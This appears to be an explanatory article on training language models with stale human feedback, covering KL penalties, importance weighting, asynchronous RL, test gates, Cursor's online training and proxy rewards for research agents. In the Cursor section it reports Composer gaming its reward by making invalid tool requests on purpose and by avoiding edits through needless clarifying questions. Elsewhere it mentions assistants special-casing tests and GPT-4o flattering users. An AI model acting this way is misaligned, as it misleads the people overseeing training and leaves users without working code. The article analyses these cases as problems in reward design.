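$$\text{training reward} = \hat r - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right]$$

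The *KL divergence* is zero if the two versions behave identically and grows as their behaviour becomes more different. If the share of rewrites rises from 10% to 70% and nothing else changes, the divergence is $0.7 \ln 7 + 0.3 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.03$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Ackermann and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.05, whether the change is useful or harmful. Training therefore favours the change only if it raises the average score by more than that.

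*Importance weighting* instead gives more weight to old labels on behaviour that is now common. For a comparison between responses $a$ and $b$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

In the same example, a comparison between two rewrites gets a weight of $(0.7/0.1)^2 = 49$, and one between two minimal fixes gets $(0.3/0.9)^2 \approx 0.11$. These weights give the reward model the right mix of examples on average, but only about 1% of the old comparisons are between two rewrites, and those get almost half the total weight. A standard approximation divides the number of comparisons by the average squared weight, which is 25 here, so 1,000 old comparisons are about as useful as 40 new ones.

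Ackermann and colleagues used importance weights to retrain a reward model two or three times during training, without new labels. On a summarisation task, a small model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%. A larger reward model, rather than people, provided the labels and judged the summaries. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 or 4 points.

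Importance weights may not explain most of this improvement. To reduce noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns even a ratio of a million into 1.014. After each retraining, they also began measuring the KL penalty from the latest version of the model, which let it move further from the original. In a separate single-seed test, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the same training with the new reference point reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in that test.

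Another approach, DIAL, adapts a reward model trained on old preferences to the current model's responses during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that this made training faster and improved results on a separate evaluation. But if maintainers dislike something the old version of the model never did, no such method can detect this without new labels.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests tracking how much several reward models disagree. Developers can then subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Suppose three reward models score patch A at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and patch B at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. B has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.7. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so training favours A. B is still worth sending to the maintainers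 to label, because the reward models would learn more from its label than from A's. The penalty fails if the reward models all make the same mistake, as they might if they were all trained on short patches and learned that longer is better.

### When the responses are stale as well

Language-model training often uses stale answers even when it doesn't have to wait for human feedback. Long answers take time to write, and a system that waits for the slowest one in each batch leaves expensive machines idle. *Asynchronous* training avoids this by having some machines write answers while others update the model, so each update uses answers from a slightly older version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the theory behind the standard algorithms assumes answers from the current model, so recent results with language models tend to fall slightly outside that theory.

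*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much staleness several algorithms could tolerate when a reward model scored the answers. Online DPO was the most robust, and larger language models tolerated staleness better. Asynchronous training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 40% faster than synchronous training and reached the same final performance.

Song, Xu and colleagues studied when such training breaks down. They trained small Llama models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with automatic rewards, and gave the answer-writing copy new parameters only once every $S$ updates. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

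| Updates between synchronisations ($S$) | Highest tested learning rate that stayed stable | Lowest tested rate that led to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 16 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 32 | $0.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

At the limit, $S$ times the learning rate was roughly constant, so doubling the interval meant halving the learning rate. This fits the staleness formula above, because the old and new parameters can differ by at most the number of updates times the size of each update.

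Unstable runs could improve for a while before they collapsed, so early progress was a poor guide to stability. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. With $S = 32$, training at a rate of $10^{-7}$ collapsed after 320 updates, while training at a rate only 20% lower was still stable after about 1,400. Most settings were run only once, though three repeats at $S = 32$ gave the same collapse times.

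These tests used GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a system for large-scale asynchronous training that adds importance weights for each token, but still reports sudden or slow drops in performance as a typical form of instability. Stale answers are manageable with a suitable algorithm, however. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) found that a simple method designed for older answers equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, and needed fewer samples.

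Stale human labels are harder to deal with than old mathematics answers, which a program can check as reliably as new ones. A reward model trained on old labels may score a new patch incorrectly, and reweighting the patches can't correct that score.

### Combining automatic checks with predicted preferences

The coding assistant's tests can run on every new patch, so a stale reward model doesn't have to do all the work. Developers can add the two signals or use the tests as a *gate*, which gives a patch its predicted approval score only if it passes. Suppose passing is worth 1 and predicted approval runs from 0 to 1:

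| Patch | Tests | Predicted approval | Sum, approval weight 1 | Sum, approval weight 2 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B | Pass | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| C | Pass | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

With an approval weight of 2, a failing patch that the reward model scores highly earns more reward than a working patch that it scores poorly. Han and colleagues faced the same danger in a live product when they put too much weight on heart emojis.

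A gate stops an outdated reward model from rewarding failing patches, but the assistant may learn little from hard bugs. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a group in which every patch scores zero provides no training signal. If 10% of patches for a hard bug pass, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no passing patches. A weighted sum would still distinguish better failures from worse ones.

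A gate also can't stop the assistant from special-casing the tests, since those patches pass. The reward model has to give them lower scores, and it may not do so if its labels date from before the assistant started writing such patches.

Training in separate stages suits delayed human judgements, because the assistant can learn from tests while the judgements accumulate and from preferences afterwards. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested this order and its reverse. Training only on tasks with checkable answers, or only on tasks without them, did little to improve performance on the other kind and sometimes reduced it. Training on one kind and then the other led to significant improvements.

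The same study found that DPO with less frequent updates to the answer-writing model performed nearly as well as fully online training, and clearly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit of fresh responses without constant updates. However, neither result involves human judgements that arrive weeks late.

### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reduces staleness by using signals that arrive within minutes or hours and releasing new models several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At that speed, a 14-day-old judgement would be about 170 to 220 checkpoints out of date.

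A simplified version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever the estimated chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

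The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate and the number of opportunities was the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. Most interactions are short enough for users to respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automatic evaluations to check each checkpoint for regressions before deciding whether to release it.

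In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to use a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent had a 20% chance of success. Its average reward would be −0.6 if it tried and 0 if it made an invalid request. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. This is a form of the problem with censored feedback, except that the agent itself caused the data to go missing.

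In another case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to avoid risky ones by asking clarifying questions. Monitoring showed the share of responses with edits falling sharply, so the company changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. This seems right for broken requests and needless questions. It is less convincing for code that looks good but fails months later, or for the kind of flattery that users of GPT-4o initially liked.

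Both posts come from the company that sells these tools, and neither gives sample sizes or margins of error for the changes. Other research supports some of their reasoning. Song, Xu and colleagues' results confirm that stale data can destabilise training, but methods designed for older answers have also succeeded, which suggests that training doesn't always need nearly current data. The evidence that Cursor's signals measure quality is weaker. *Merged, Not Measured* notes that even a merge is only a weak indicator of later quality. An edit that merely stays in the code may therefore not be a good one.

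The company expects its agents to work longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback less frequently, but on a finished piece of work. A five-hour cycle would no longer guarantee that the feedback was about the current model.

### Research agents with a proxy score and a final evaluation

Training an AI research agent involves a similar choice between frequent scores along the way and a more meaningful evaluation at the end. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) compared training on each in *Learning What to Investigate Next*. Their system, MIRA, separates choosing the next investigation from carrying it out. The researchers trained only the part that chooses investigations, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

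The agent could see a *proxy* score for its best result so far while it worked. The researchers ran a separate *gold* evaluation only after the agent submitted its final result. In proxy training, the reward for each decision was the increase, if any, in the best proxy score. If the score went from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.7, the rewards were 0.3, 0 and 0.2. In gold training, the agent received a reward of 1 at the end if its result met the success criterion and 0 otherwise.

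A model that also predicted the remaining reward helped assign credit to earlier decisions. The system could update this predictor during an episode, so the researchers corrected for differences between versions. Without the correction, a change in the predictor could look like progress by the agent.

The gold evaluation of their main training method, MIRA-AC, gave these results, with 100 attempts in each area:

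| Area and measure | Untrained | Trained on gold result | Trained on proxy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding equations: solved | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Discovering physical laws: solved | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Designing neural networks: wins over untrained agent | – | 49 | 58 |
| Finding causal networks: solved | 76 | 56 | 48 |

Neither signal was better overall. Gold training did better on equations and causal networks, and proxy training did better on physical laws and neural networks. Across the three training methods that the researchers tried with both signals, gold training did better in six comparisons and proxy training in four, with two ties. With 100 attempts, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the gaps in the table is clear evidence that one signal is better than the other.

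The decline on causal networks is too large to be sampling noise in the evaluation, but proxy training doesn't inevitably cause it. Another method trained on that area's proxy scores solved 84 tasks. A version of MIRA-AC that learned its decisions from proxy scores in the other three areas also solved 84, although its reward predictor had already been trained on data from causal networks.

Training on proxy scores can therefore improve an agent's final results, but Samanta and colleagues don't know how closely the proxy and gold evaluations must agree for this to work. Their gold evaluation was an automatic test that ran as soon as the agent submitted its work, so it lacked the delay of a human verdict. They haven't tested investigations that last hours or days, where they expect staleness to matter much more.
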